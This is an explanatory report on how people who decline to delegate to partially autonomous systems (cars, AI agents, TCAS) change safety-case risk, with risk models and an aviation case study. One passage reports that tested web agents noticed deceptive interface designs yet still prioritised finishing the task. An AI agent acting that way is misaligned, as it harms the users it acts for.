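# How users who refuse to delegate affect the safety case for partially autonomous AI

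## Delegation, refusal and how risk adds up

A partially autonomous system can do all or part of a task by itself, while a person can still do the task, supervise the system or take the task back. Examples include driver assistance in cars, insulin pumps that adjust their own doses, trading programs and AI agents that write software. Some users delegate, which means they let the system decide and act without approving each step. Others refuse, in ways that range from never switching it on to cancelling a single decision. When both kinds of user share a road or a market, they form a mixed population, meaning one whose users differ in how much they delegate.

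Before a company deploys a partially autonomous AI system, it often has to show that the system is acceptably safe, which engineers normally do with a safety case. Most safety evidence describes either the machine working alone or an average user. In practice some users delegate and others refuse, so total risk can be well above or below what this evidence suggests.

### What goes into a safety case

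A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The British Standards Institution gives nearly the same definition in *safety case* (2023), an entry in its glossary for automated vehicles. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers and hospitals later adopted the method, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

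*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about some property of the system. Evidence is whatever establishes the relevant facts, such as test results or simulations. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. For a lane-keeping system, the claim might be that drivers who have it crash no more often on motorways than they would without it. The evidence might be track tests and a year of crash records. The argument would explain why those results support the claim, for example because the tests covered the situations in which cars leave their lanes and the drivers in the records resemble the drivers who will buy the car. That resemblance is an assumption, which means the argument needs it but the evidence does not establish it.

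Making a safety case includes writing down its assumptions. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, and *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) quotes a description of assurance cases as giving "defeasible reasons for believing that a claim is true". Defeasible reasons are good reasons that new facts can overturn. A fact about users can overturn a safety case just as completely as a physical defect, such as a cracked weld.

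A safety case relies on assumptions about users at several points, beginning with the stated use. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) has the manufacturer claim acceptable safety for the intended use and the company that operates the system claim it for the concrete use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) has a similar division, with one safety case for buying a system and, where conditions differ, another for operating it. A private car or a personal AI agent often has no operating company behind it. In those cases nobody makes the claim about concrete use, so the manufacturer's assumptions about the user have to cover everyone.

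Users who refuse to delegate also affect the safety case through its stated environment. Other people are part of the conditions a system works under, and on a public road they include everyone who declined to buy it. Hazard analysis is a third way these users affect the case, since the Ministry of Defence requires contractors to consider where people might help to cause an accident and where they might prevent one. The ministry also requires contractors to remove a hazard if they can, then try substitution and engineering controls, and only then turn to administrative controls, which include human factors. A safety case that depends on an alert user therefore relies on one of the weaker remedies. Contractors must record their assumptions so that somebody else can review and reconstruct the risk estimate, although according to a note in the ministry's standard, they can anticipate usage only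 to a limited extent.

Lee and colleagues point out that developers evaluate many AI systems against an existing human or automated system that nobody formally certified, so the claim becomes "no worse than baseline". For a partially autonomous system, the baseline is usually people doing the task by hand. But the people who keep doing it by hand after release may be quite different from those who stop.

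All of this changes over time, and Feakins and colleagues are most critical of current AI practice on this point. They argue that a safety case should run from early design to decommissioning, whereas AI developers tend to assemble one around the decision to deploy. They compare this with aerospace, where an engine's safety depends on engineering decisions throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only one part of the argument. Refusal makes their criticism more pressing because developers learn how many users will refuse only after release, and that number can change with news coverage of the product. A rising switch-off rate should count as what the Ministry of Defence calls counter-evidence, meaning facts that could refute a safety claim.

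### Four ways to refuse

Developers can measure little about a person who never uses the system, since no log records what she does by hand. Her risk can still change from the old, manual level, depending on what everyone around her does.

When the system is switched off, the fallback (the person or mechanism that takes over when automation stops) is a human who may have been thinking about something else and may be out of practice. A safety case therefore has to include the risk of this handover as well as the risk of the manual operation that follows.

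Someone who approves every step keeps the system running but stands in front of each action. Risk then turns on the reviewer's miss rate, the share of dangerous actions that she fails to catch. Suppose an agent proposes something dangerous once in 100 steps. A reviewer who misses one in five of these lets harm through once in 500 steps. A bored reviewer who misses four in five lets it through once in 125, which is barely better than having no reviewer, and she still counts herself as a person who doesn't delegate. (Software developers who approve an agent's actions one by one know the problem.)

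The narrowest kind of refusal is the override, in which a user who generally delegates replaces or cancels what the system does or advises in a particular instance. When users override the system matters more than how often they do it.

The agent's design determines which of these options a user has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as separate from capability, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. It names its five levels of autonomy after the user's remaining role.

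| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Helps on request, and acts on its own suggestions only after approval | The whole plan and workflow |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and works on its share in parallel | Edits the plan, divides the work, takes over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and works over long stretches, and asks for preferences and expertise | Gives feedback, pauses the agent, requests changes, but may have no way to take over |
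| 4. Approver | Works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approves or rejects, supplies passwords, chooses beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5. Observer | Plans, acts and works around obstacles alone | Reads activity logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

Users approve each action at level 1, but they can't at level 5, where a dissatisfied user can only stop the agent or leave it alone. A person who would have been content to correct a level 2 agent occasionally must then choose between full delegation and none, so raising the level of autonomy may turn mild refusers into complete ones.

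Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would attest the highest level at which an agent operates. They suggest that the supporting evidence could strengthen a safety case. An agent at level 3, for example, might count as safe in some high-stakes settings because it will consult its user before it acts. That argument depends on the user answering, and answering with some care. Elsewhere they acknowledge this concern, listing "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4 and noting that an agent that needs only one simple approval to succeed at a risky task poses a similar risk to a level 5 agent. A certificate would in any case set only the maximum level, and users would operate the agent at various levels beneath it.

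### Why people refuse

The best-known explanation for refusing to delegate is that people give up on a machine after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which participants tied a bonus either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers and predicted how well real applicants had later done. They were randomly assigned to see 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, 15 of their own, both, or nothing. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would earn the bonus on ten more applicants. The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies, but people who had seen it forecast were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

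These results suggest that experience with a system can make doubters less willing to delegate to it, because a system in real use will make mistakes that people can see. This is a problem for the safety case if developers are hoping that experience will persuade doubters to delegate.

Giving people a little control over a model's forecasts removes much of their aversion to using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked on a mathematics test, and told them that the available model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among participants who could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use them. The share was 76% among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. Participants with the 10-percentile allowance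 used less than half of it, moving the forecasts by 4.71 percentiles on average. The groups with some control also forecast more accurately than the group without it. In a later experiment in the same paper, the size of the allowance made no difference to how many people accepted the model.

"Overcoming Algorithm Aversion" acknowledges that human adjustments often make forecasts worse. Allowing them still helped because people who would have ignored the model mostly followed it, and a 10-percentile cap limited the harm from their changes to its test-score forecasts. No such cap applies when a driver grabs the wheel, so the result is good evidence about what makes people accept automation but much weaker evidence that giving them some control improves outcomes in a car.

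Other people refuse because they value making the decision themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) measured this with a laboratory game in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Participants stated the minimum terms on which they would delegate a decision to another player. Each choice, keeping or delegating, amounted to a gamble, and participants later put a price on both gambles when there was no longer a decision to make. Most had agreed to delegate only if it gave them a gamble they valued more than the one they got by keeping the decision. Accuracy figures won't do much to persuade such people, because doubts about accuracy aren't why they refuse.

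How much people want to delegate also varies by task. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI system to do if it could do them completely. Each person judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Across all answers, 16.0% chose "none" and 15.0% chose "the entire amount". Mental health and emotional support drew the most refusals, at 31.8%, compared with 10.4% for travel. In personal finance, 18.7% wanted no automation and 17.0% wanted full automation, so any company that sells a financial agent to the public should expect both groups among its customers.

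Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of how much automation people wanted. One more point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with about 0.47 of a point more desired automation. Worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with slightly less desired automation, which fits the finding that people value deciding for its own sake. Concern about privacy was not associated with desired automation after adjustment for the other factors.

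Wheeler and colleagues read the written answers as a wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. One respondent wanted it to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Two-thirds of the answers asked for some kind of help or collaboration, which gives this reading some support, but only 8.8% explicitly asked for review, approval or override. People who want to be involved won't necessarily check the AI's work. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and no respondent had just watched an agent go wrong.

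### When refusal is well founded

A person has good reason to refuse on safety grounds when, in her actual situation, doing the task by hand has a lower expected harm than using the system. This can be true even if the system is better on average, because she may be outside the use and environment that the safety case covers, or she may know something that the system can't detect. Feng and colleagues recommend their lowest level of autonomy for high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise, where an agent's mistakes are especially harmful.

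Known weaknesses in an agent can also justify refusing to delegate. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents that operate websites on 16 kinds of dark pattern, which are deceptive interface designs such as a consent box that is already ticked. The agents ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, now several generations old. They often failed to notice the deception, and when they did notice, they still tended to put finishing the task first. Users therefore had a sound reason not to let those agents shop alone. People doing the tasks themselves also fell for dark patterns, out of habit and haste. Human supervision of the agent helped, but it narrowed supervisors' attention and increased their mental load, and the pair still fell for some designs.

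The same test can also count against refusing. Feng and colleagues note that when information is too complex for the user to follow, involving her may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided alone. Her confidence in her own judgment is poor evidence, since people in the forecasting experiments abandoned a model that had just outperformed the human. Some users refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as keeping a skill in practice or enjoying driving. Those are good reasons, but whoever writes the safety case still has to account for the risk these refusals add.

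So far we have considered one user with one machine. On a road or in a market, whether a user is right to refuse to delegate also depends on how many others refuse.

### Coupling: when one person's choice changes another's risk

Coupling is the degree to which one user's choice to delegate or refuse changes the risk that others bear. A simple model shows what it does to the total. Suppose a share *d* of users delegate and the rest operate by hand, and suppose that users meet in random pairs, as cars do at junctions. Let *a* be the rate of harm when two delegators meet, *m* the rate when two manual users meet, and *x* the rate when one of each meets. Two delegators meet in a share *d*² of encounters, two manual users in (1 − *d*)², and a mixed pair in 2*d*(1 − *d*), because either party may be the delegator. Total risk is then

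R(d) = d²a + (1 − d)²m + 2d(1 − d)x

With illustrative values, per million encounters, of *a* = 1, *m* = 10 and *x* = 12, encounters between automated systems are ten times safer than those between people. Mixed encounters are a bit worse than purely manual ones, perhaps because each party misjudges what the other will do. The formula then reduces to 10 + 4*d* − 13*d*².

| Share who delegate | Risk in a delegator's encounters | Risk in a refuser's encounters | Total risk |
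|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.15 | 10.4 | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| 0.31 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 11.0 | 8.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 3.1 |
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 |

Total risk rises at first, peaks at about 10.3 when about 15% of users delegate, and does not return to its starting level until about 31% do. A company that tested its machines only with one another would correctly measure a 90% reduction in risk, but the product it released would make the road slightly more dangerous.

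That early rise occurs exactly when *x* exceeds *m*. If mixed encounters are no worse than manual ones, and automated ones are better, no level of adoption can push the total above its starting point. The result therefore depends heavily on *x*, the number a developer is least likely to have. Accident records from before release give *m*, and tests of the machines among themselves give *a*, but neither source includes mixed encounters.

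Refusal can therefore be well founded at one time and not at another. If one person switches to delegating, her risk per encounter changes by 2 − 13*d*. This change is positive below about 15% adoption, so she is safer if she refuses. Above that level, she is safer if she delegates. As adoption spreads, refusers' risk rises from 10 towards 12 even though their behaviour stays the same.

At 90% adoption the total has dropped to about 3.1. Encounters that involve at least one refuser make up 19% of all encounters and produce nearly three-quarters of the harm. Persuading the last tenth of users to delegate would cut the remaining risk by two-thirds. A forecast that assumed no special trouble in mixed encounters, and so set *x* at 5.5, halfway between *a* and *m*, would have predicted a total of 1.9.

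The model's most doubtful assumption is that delegators and refusers meet at random. If they keep entirely apart, for instance in separate lanes, there are no mixed encounters and risk falls linearly from 10 to 1. In practice, *x* also changes as people learn how machines behave and engineers revise the machines. The values here are only illustrative, but the formula is useful for identifying what needs to be measured.

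### Correlation: when people refuse in the wrong places

A system that warns or commands a person prevents harm only if she follows it. Call *p* the chance that she does in a given situation, and *b* the harm that this prevents. The obvious estimate multiplies the average of one by the average of the other. The correct average, with E standing for the mean over all situations, is

E[pb] = E[p]E[b] + Cov(p, b)

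The last term, the covariance, is positive if people tend to follow the machine in cases where following it helps most, and negative if they tend to refuse in those cases.

Suppose two situations are equally common. In the mild one, following the machine prevents 2 units of harm, and people follow it 90% of the time. In the severe one, following it prevents 10 units, but people do so only 30% of the time. Average compliance is 60% and the average benefit of complying is 6 units, so multiplying them gives an estimate of 3.6 units of harm prevented. Both averages are accurate, but the actual figure is half of 0.9 × 2 plus half of 0.3 × 10, or 2.4 units, a third less than the estimate. If the compliance rates were reversed, the benefit would be 4.8 units, twice as much for the same average compliance. Researchers have measured the harmful pattern, in which compliance is lower where it would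 prevent more harm, among pilots who do not follow collision-avoidance commands.

Dietvorst and colleagues report that people consider algorithms consistent but think humans are better at spotting exceptions to the rule. Users who believe this will go along with the machine in routine cases and overrule it in unusual ones. Whether this helps depends on the unusual cases. If they are the emergencies that engineers built the system to handle, the covariance is negative and large.

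If users override the system in cases it handles badly, following the machine would cause harm there, so *b* is negative and an override improves safety. Suppose two situations are equally common, and following the machine adds 2 units of harm in the first and prevents 10 in the second. Users who always follow it get an average benefit of 4. Users who always override it in the first situation and never in the second do better, with an average of 5. If they follow it 90% of the time in the first situation and 30% in the second, as in the earlier pattern, the average benefit falls to 0.6.

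An overall compliance rate, however precise, therefore can't support a claim about benefit. That claim needs evidence of whether people followed the machine in each situation, with severe situations counted separately.

### Selection: when delegators were different to begin with

Once a system is in use, the natural test of comparing people who delegate with people who don't can overstate its benefit. Suppose drivers who adopt an assistance system had 8 crashes over some fixed distance when they drove by hand, and have 6 with the system. Drivers who refuse it have 12. The system reduced the adopters' crashes by 25%, from 8 to 6, but comparing adopters with refusers gives a 50% reduction, from 12 to 6.

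The system accounts for 2 of the 6 crashes that separate the groups. The other 4 are a selection effect, meaning they arise because the people or situations that end up delegated differ from those that don't. A direct comparison of the groups therefore gives a risk ratio (the probability of harm with the system divided by the probability without it) of 0.5, when the true ratio is 0.75.

Neither figure applies to the whole population, where the average falls from 10 crashes to 9, or by 10%, if half of all drivers adopt the system. An experimenter could measure this directly by offering the system to a random half of drivers and comparing everyone who got the offer, whether or not they accepted it, with everyone who didn't, provided that the two groups' choices don't affect each other on the road. For a safety case about a mixed population, this 10% is often the relevant number. It doesn't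 show how much more the average would improve if the refusers adopted the system too. The system might also cut their crashes by a quarter, from 12 to 9, or they might be refusing because it works poorly on the roads they use.

Selection can also hide a benefit. If the starting points are swapped, the worse drivers adopt the system and go from 12 crashes to 9, while the better drivers refuse it and stay at 8. The system again prevents a quarter of the adopters' crashes, but it appears to cause crashes in a naive comparison of the two groups because adopters still crash more than refusers.

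The same thing happens within one person's day if she delegates the easy stretches and keeps the hard ones. Dietvorst and colleagues found a similar effect in their forecasting data. Participants who could change only 10 forecasts changed them by 10.58 percentiles on average, while participants who could freely change all 20 changed them by an average of 8.18. The restricted group's average was higher because they had picked the 10 forecasts they most wanted to change. When only the 10 largest changes by each unrestricted participant were counted, the unrestricted group's average was higher, at 12.82 percentiles.

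Surveys of refusal can leave out some of the people who refuse. Wheeler and colleagues recruited only adults who had used AI before, and put their open question about how the AI should work only to respondents who wanted it to do at least some of the task. Their account of how people want to delegate therefore excludes those who wanted no delegation at all.

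## Pilots who do not follow collision-avoidance commands

Regulators worldwide require large passenger and cargo aircraft to carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which can issue commands to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. On most aircraft, TCAS selects the maneuver and the pilot carries it out, so a pilot who ignores a command overrides the system. Radar can record the pilot's response, which makes aviation one of the few fields with good data on overrides. Coupling is also unusually strong, because each crew's safety depends on how the other crew responds to its own command.

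### How TCAS produces a command

TCAS finds other aircraft through their transponders, radio devices that reply to a signal with the aircraft's altitude. It calculates the distance from the delay before each reply, and how quickly that distance is shrinking from a series of replies. It then estimates how long it will take the two aircraft to reach their closest point. For example, two jets 7.5 nautical miles apart and closing head-on at a combined 900 knots have 30 seconds.

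When that time runs short, the crew hears a traffic alert ("traffic, traffic") and should prepare to act and look for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a vertical-speed command such as to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or to level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate through their transponders so that one commands a climb and the other a descent. TCAS reassesses the danger every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the command.

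*Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) explains that TCAS selects and times its commands on the assumption that the pilot starts to respond after 5 seconds and accelerates vertically at 0.25g. An aircraft in level flight then needs another 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, so it should be climbing or descending at full rate about 8 seconds after the command, and a slower response reduces the margin that the designers were relying on.

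### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots aboard and a Tupolev TU154M with 69 people aboard were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision from flight recorders, radio recordings and radar in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

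| Seconds before collision | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | | Controller starts telling the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS command to descend | TCAS command to climb, just as the crew begins to descend |
| 34 | Crew begins to descend | |
| 29 | | Controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | TCAS command to descend faster | |
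| 13 | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | |
| 8 | | TCAS command to climb faster |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, which stopped the descent from getting steeper, but pushed forward again after the controller repeated his instruction to descend. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

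The controller did not know about either TCAS command. He was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning on his screen, and he missed the Boeing crew's report because of overlapping radio calls.

According to simulations by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, the original commands would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately. The Tupolev crew might even have survived by ignoring both TCAS and the controller and staying level, because the Boeing descended about 1,100 feet before the impact and would probably have passed well below them. The Tupolev's descent cancelled out the Boeing crew's manoeuvre, so the Boeing's pilots died even though they had followed their commands.

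The Tupolev crew were obeying a controller, whose job was to keep aircraft apart, and had already begun to descend when TCAS issued a command to climb. The BFU also found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Other crews have also followed a controller's instruction instead of a TCAS command. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022) describes an Airbus A321 that received a command to climb when it was 300 feet above a Boeing 737. The pilot eventually descended as the controller had instructed, and later said he had preferred to avoid the other aircraft by sight. The two aircraft passed less than two nautical miles apart horizontally and 100 feet apart vertically. In an earlier near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, two wide-body aircraft carrying 677 people missed each other "purely by chance", according to SKYbrary, an online library of aviation safety.

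### What changed in the rules and the software

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller instructs otherwise. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre opposite to a command. It also recommended better training and a data link that would show controllers which commands the crews received.

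Under the rules SKYbrary now sets out, a TCAS command takes precedence over a controller's instructions. Pilots must follow it even if they believe they can see the other aircraft, unless doing so would clearly endanger their own. Guidance in the United States has been less strict. Londner and Moss cite a 2013 Federal Aviation Administration circular that lets crews decline a command if they have definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and can stay safely clear of it.

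The software change deals with crews who still don't follow commands. Before the collision, engineers had developed CP 112, a modification that improved TCAS's ability to reverse a command. EUROCONTROL's analysis for the BFU found that TCAS with this modification would have issued a reversal at Überlingen. If the Boeing crew had followed it and climbed, the aircraft would have had enough vertical separation even with the Tupolev still descending. Engineers later included improved reversal logic in TCAS version 7.1, which European rules require. The system can now compensate for one crew that goes the wrong way, but only if the other crew reverses a manoeuvre it has just begun.

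### How often pilots follow commands

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined how often pilots comply with collision-avoidance commands. It used 12 months of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busy airspace of western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. The analysis included 1,176 initial commands that lasted at least 8 seconds, since a shorter command may end before a pilot can respond.

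The study judged compliance in two ways. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed at a fixed moment with the speed that the command requires. Method B also allows for the 5-second reaction time and 0.25g acceleration that the designers assumed, and for the aircraft's motion when the command arrived. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS tells its pilot to climb. A pilot who responds exactly as assumed will still be descending at about 50 feet per minute after 8 seconds. Method B counts this as following the command, but Method A does not.

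| | Method A, after 8 s | Method A, after 12 s | Method B, after 8 s | Method B, after 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assessed commands, followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| All assessed commands, opposite response | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| Climb, followed | 22% | 21% | 30% | 21% |
| Descend, followed | 25% | 31% | 34% | 31% |
| Level off from a descent, followed | 42% | 68% | 69% | 68% |
| Level off from a climb, followed | 44% | 58% | 62% | 57% |

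The choice of method matters most for opposite responses. After the first version of the study, the international associations of pilots and controllers warned in a joint reminder, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, that 34% of commands had led to manoeuvres in the opposite direction. Most of those were probably slow responses. Many crews told to level off were climbing or descending at over 2,000 feet per minute and were still going the same way 8 seconds later. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends on its page *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS)* that airlines use Method B when they monitor their own pilots.

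Method B is more lenient but still shows low compliance with the most urgent kinds of command. At best, pilots properly followed about a third of climb and descend commands. Another 35% to 42% got a weak response, in which the pilot moved the right way but too slowly or too little. Opposite responses were rare, at 9 out of 270 after 8 seconds, but a response of this kind caused the Überlingen collision.

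Only five of the second commands that Michalski and Drozdowski analysed were reversals, and pilots followed two of them as required within 8 seconds. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they give little reason to assume that crews will reverse promptly when the improved software issues a reversal.

These results fit with older radar studies that Londner and Moss cite, in which compliance with climb and descend commands ranged from 41% to 59%. Other estimates of the share of commands not followed were lower, ranging from 1% to 35%, according to SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey*. Those estimates predate a voluntary survey that drew 3,800 responses from pilots in 90 countries. SKYbrary's page on the radar study, *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, last modified in March 2025, still gives the rates in the table and states that the study did not examine why pilots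 failed to comply.

Some crews never receive a command because their TCAS is in alert-only mode, which announces traffic but doesn't tell the pilot what to do. Crews may select this mode after certain failures, such as the loss of an engine. In a 14-day sample of 122,068 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 in alert-only mode, or about 50 a day, after excluding low-altitude flying and periods under five minutes. They believe most were mistakes by the crew. The mistake is easy to miss because nearby traffic still appears on the display.

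TCAS was not operating at all on another 1,715 flights. Many of these may have been legal, since European rules usually let an airline fly for up to ten days with a broken unit. Together the two groups made up about 2% of flights. If aircraft met at random, about 4% of pairs would include at least one that couldn't receive commands. The other aircraft's TCAS could still issue a command, but it couldn't coordinate with the first aircraft, so avoiding a collision would depend on one crew.

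### Why the average compliance rate understates risk

Londner and Moss, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, tested whether a safety analysis can use the average compliance rate. They began with 80,955 encounters that US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016, in which the first command was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as following the command if the aircraft reached at least 400 feet per minute in the commanded direction within 15 seconds. By this standard, which is looser than either European method, pilots followed 56% of commands.

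The rate varied widely with the situation. Pilots followed 77% of commands to descend but only 44% of commands to climb. When the command required them to reverse an existing climb or descent, they followed it 29% of the time. (The definition accounts for part of this variation, since a pilot who is already descending at 600 feet per minute "follows" a descend command by doing nothing.) Londner and Moss used a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another, to find what best predicted compliance. It selected five factors:

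- whether the command reversed the aircraft's vertical direction
- whether the aircraft were approaching parallel runways
- whether the command was to climb or descend
- the horizontal distance between the aircraft
- the aircraft's vertical speed

They turned the results into a table that gives a probability of compliance for each combination of these factors.

Real encounters that would end in a near-collision without TCAS are too rare for this kind of test. The researchers instead simulated 3,976,080 encounters from a model of US air traffic and weighted each by how likely it was to occur. They measured safety with the risk ratio, here the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it.

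A near-collision means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The analysis covered encounters in which the first command to change vertical speed was to climb or descend. These made up about 20% of the weighted encounters but 88% of the near-collision risk.

Londner and Moss ran the analysis with three models of the pilot. In the first, pilots followed every command. In the second, they had the same 66% chance of following commands in every encounter. In the third, the chance came from the table and varied between encounters, but still averaged 66%. The risk ratio was 21% higher under the third model than under the second when both aircraft had TCAS, and 11% higher when one had TCAS and the other only a transponder.

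Average compliance was the same in both models, so the difference must come from which encounters pilots failed to comply in. Londner and Moss defined the benefit of following a command as the resulting drop in the probability of a near-collision. If following it cuts the probability from 0.5 to 0.1, the benefit is 0.4. Compliance tended to be lower where the benefit was higher, and it dropped sharply where the benefit exceeded 0.66. This is the negative covariance described in the previous section. The fixed 66% model overestimated compliance in the most dangerous encounters.

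The effect was larger with two equipped aircraft, probably because the two crews' failures tend to coincide. Suppose that a near-collision happens only if neither crew follows its command. If each crew always has a 66% chance of following, neither follows in 0.34², or 11.6%, of encounters. If both crews instead have a 90% chance in half of the encounters and a 42% chance in the other half, the average is still 66%, but neither follows in (0.1² + 0.58²)/2, or 17.3%, of encounters. With only one equipped aircraft, the crew fails to follow 34% of the time in both cases. The table of probabilities supports this explanation, because the chances of compliance with climb and descend commands were similar in the same situation. For aircraft in nearly level flight one to two nautical miles apart, they were 57% and 59%, so when one crew is unlikely to follow, the other often is too.

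These findings also matter for design. A command to climb might work better than a command to descend if pilots followed both equally well, but descending could still be safer if pilots are more likely to do it. Engineers who test TCAS only with perfectly obedient pilots would miss this. Londner and Moss add that using an average compliance rate can bias a comparison between two systems in favour of one whose most important commands are those pilots tend to ignore.

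The 21% figure may be too high because the table came from everyday encounters. The simulated benefit was greatest in encounters where the aircraft were typically level and head-on, and someone had to act. But some of the real encounters behind the same table entries were routine procedures, such as parallel departures, in which pilots could probably see the other aircraft and safely ignore the command. Pilots in real danger might comply more often than the table predicts. The figure may also be too low because the simulated pilots followed either all of their commands or none, and those who followed them always responded with the standard delay and acceleration. The simulation therefore left out the weak responses common in the European data, as well as manoeuvres like the Tupolev's.

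### When ignoring a command does little harm

Many of the commands that pilots ignored were arguably unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an analysis of US radar data in which 51% of commands went to aircraft that were already safely separated by 500 feet of altitude, the standard gap between aircraft flying under visual rules and those flying under instrument rules. Another 12% came during approaches to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together by design. IATA says that a crew in landing configuration should abandon the landing if TCAS commands a climb, and in the parallel approaches where pilots did not respond, 92% of the commands were to climb.

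The European data also supports this reply. About 65% of the commands were to level off, and TCAS typically issues these when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is at the next level. The pilot already plans to level off 1,000 feet from the other aircraft, but TCAS doesn't have that information. Following the command a few seconds late usually makes little difference.

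TCAS may therefore provide more than 55% of its possible protection at a compliance rate of 55%, because some of the commands that pilots ignore may have almost no benefit. But this argument holds only if pilots can tell within a few seconds which commands they can safely ignore. The Tupolev's commander said that the other aircraft was in sight 56 seconds before the collision, and the Tupolev's navigator later thought that the other aircraft would pass beneath them. The A321 pilot who relied on what he saw came within 100 feet of the other aircraft's altitude.

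Visibility does not explain the European figures very well either. If pilots ignored commands mainly because they could see the other aircraft, compliance should be better at high altitude, where aircraft close faster and are harder to spot. But under Method A, pilots above 29,000 feet properly followed only 4 of 28 climb commands and 7 of 40 descend commands. Even under Method B, pilots in level flight followed only 2 of 22 climb commands and none of 16 descend commands. These numbers are small, and nobody knows how many of the encounters were dangerous. Still, the simulated encounters in which following a command helped most also typically involved level flight.

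Radar evidence on outcomes is more limited. Among close encounters with a single descend command, the average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots followed it, 295 feet when their response was too weak and 60 feet when they did the opposite. There were only 18 such encounters, and Michalski and Drozdowski acknowledge that their study is poorly suited to showing directly whether non-compliance reduces safety. Despite their flaws, the simulations are better evidence on that point.

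### Letting the autopilot carry out the command

Airbus has addressed both unnecessary commands and poor responses. Its article *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* presents two functions, TCAS Alert Prevention and AP/FD TCAS. The first makes the autopilot approach its assigned altitude more gently when traffic is nearby, so that TCAS is less likely to issue a level-off command. If it works, pilots will receive fewer commands that they can safely ignore, and any command they do receive will be more likely to be necessary.

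With AP/FD TCAS, if the autopilot is on, it flies the commanded climb or descent without waiting for the pilot. If the autopilot is off, the flight director, a set of guidance marks on the pilot's main display, shows the pilot how to follow the command. The pilot still has to monitor the manoeuvre, tell the controller about it and take over if following the command would endanger the aircraft. She can also disconnect the autopilot and fly as she likes.

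If a startled or distracted pilot does nothing, a conventional aircraft does not follow the command, but an aircraft with AP/FD TCAS and the autopilot on follows it automatically. This should help most with late and weak responses, which are much more common than deliberate manoeuvres in the wrong direction. It helps less with pilots who disagree with the command, although they now have to intervene to refuse it.

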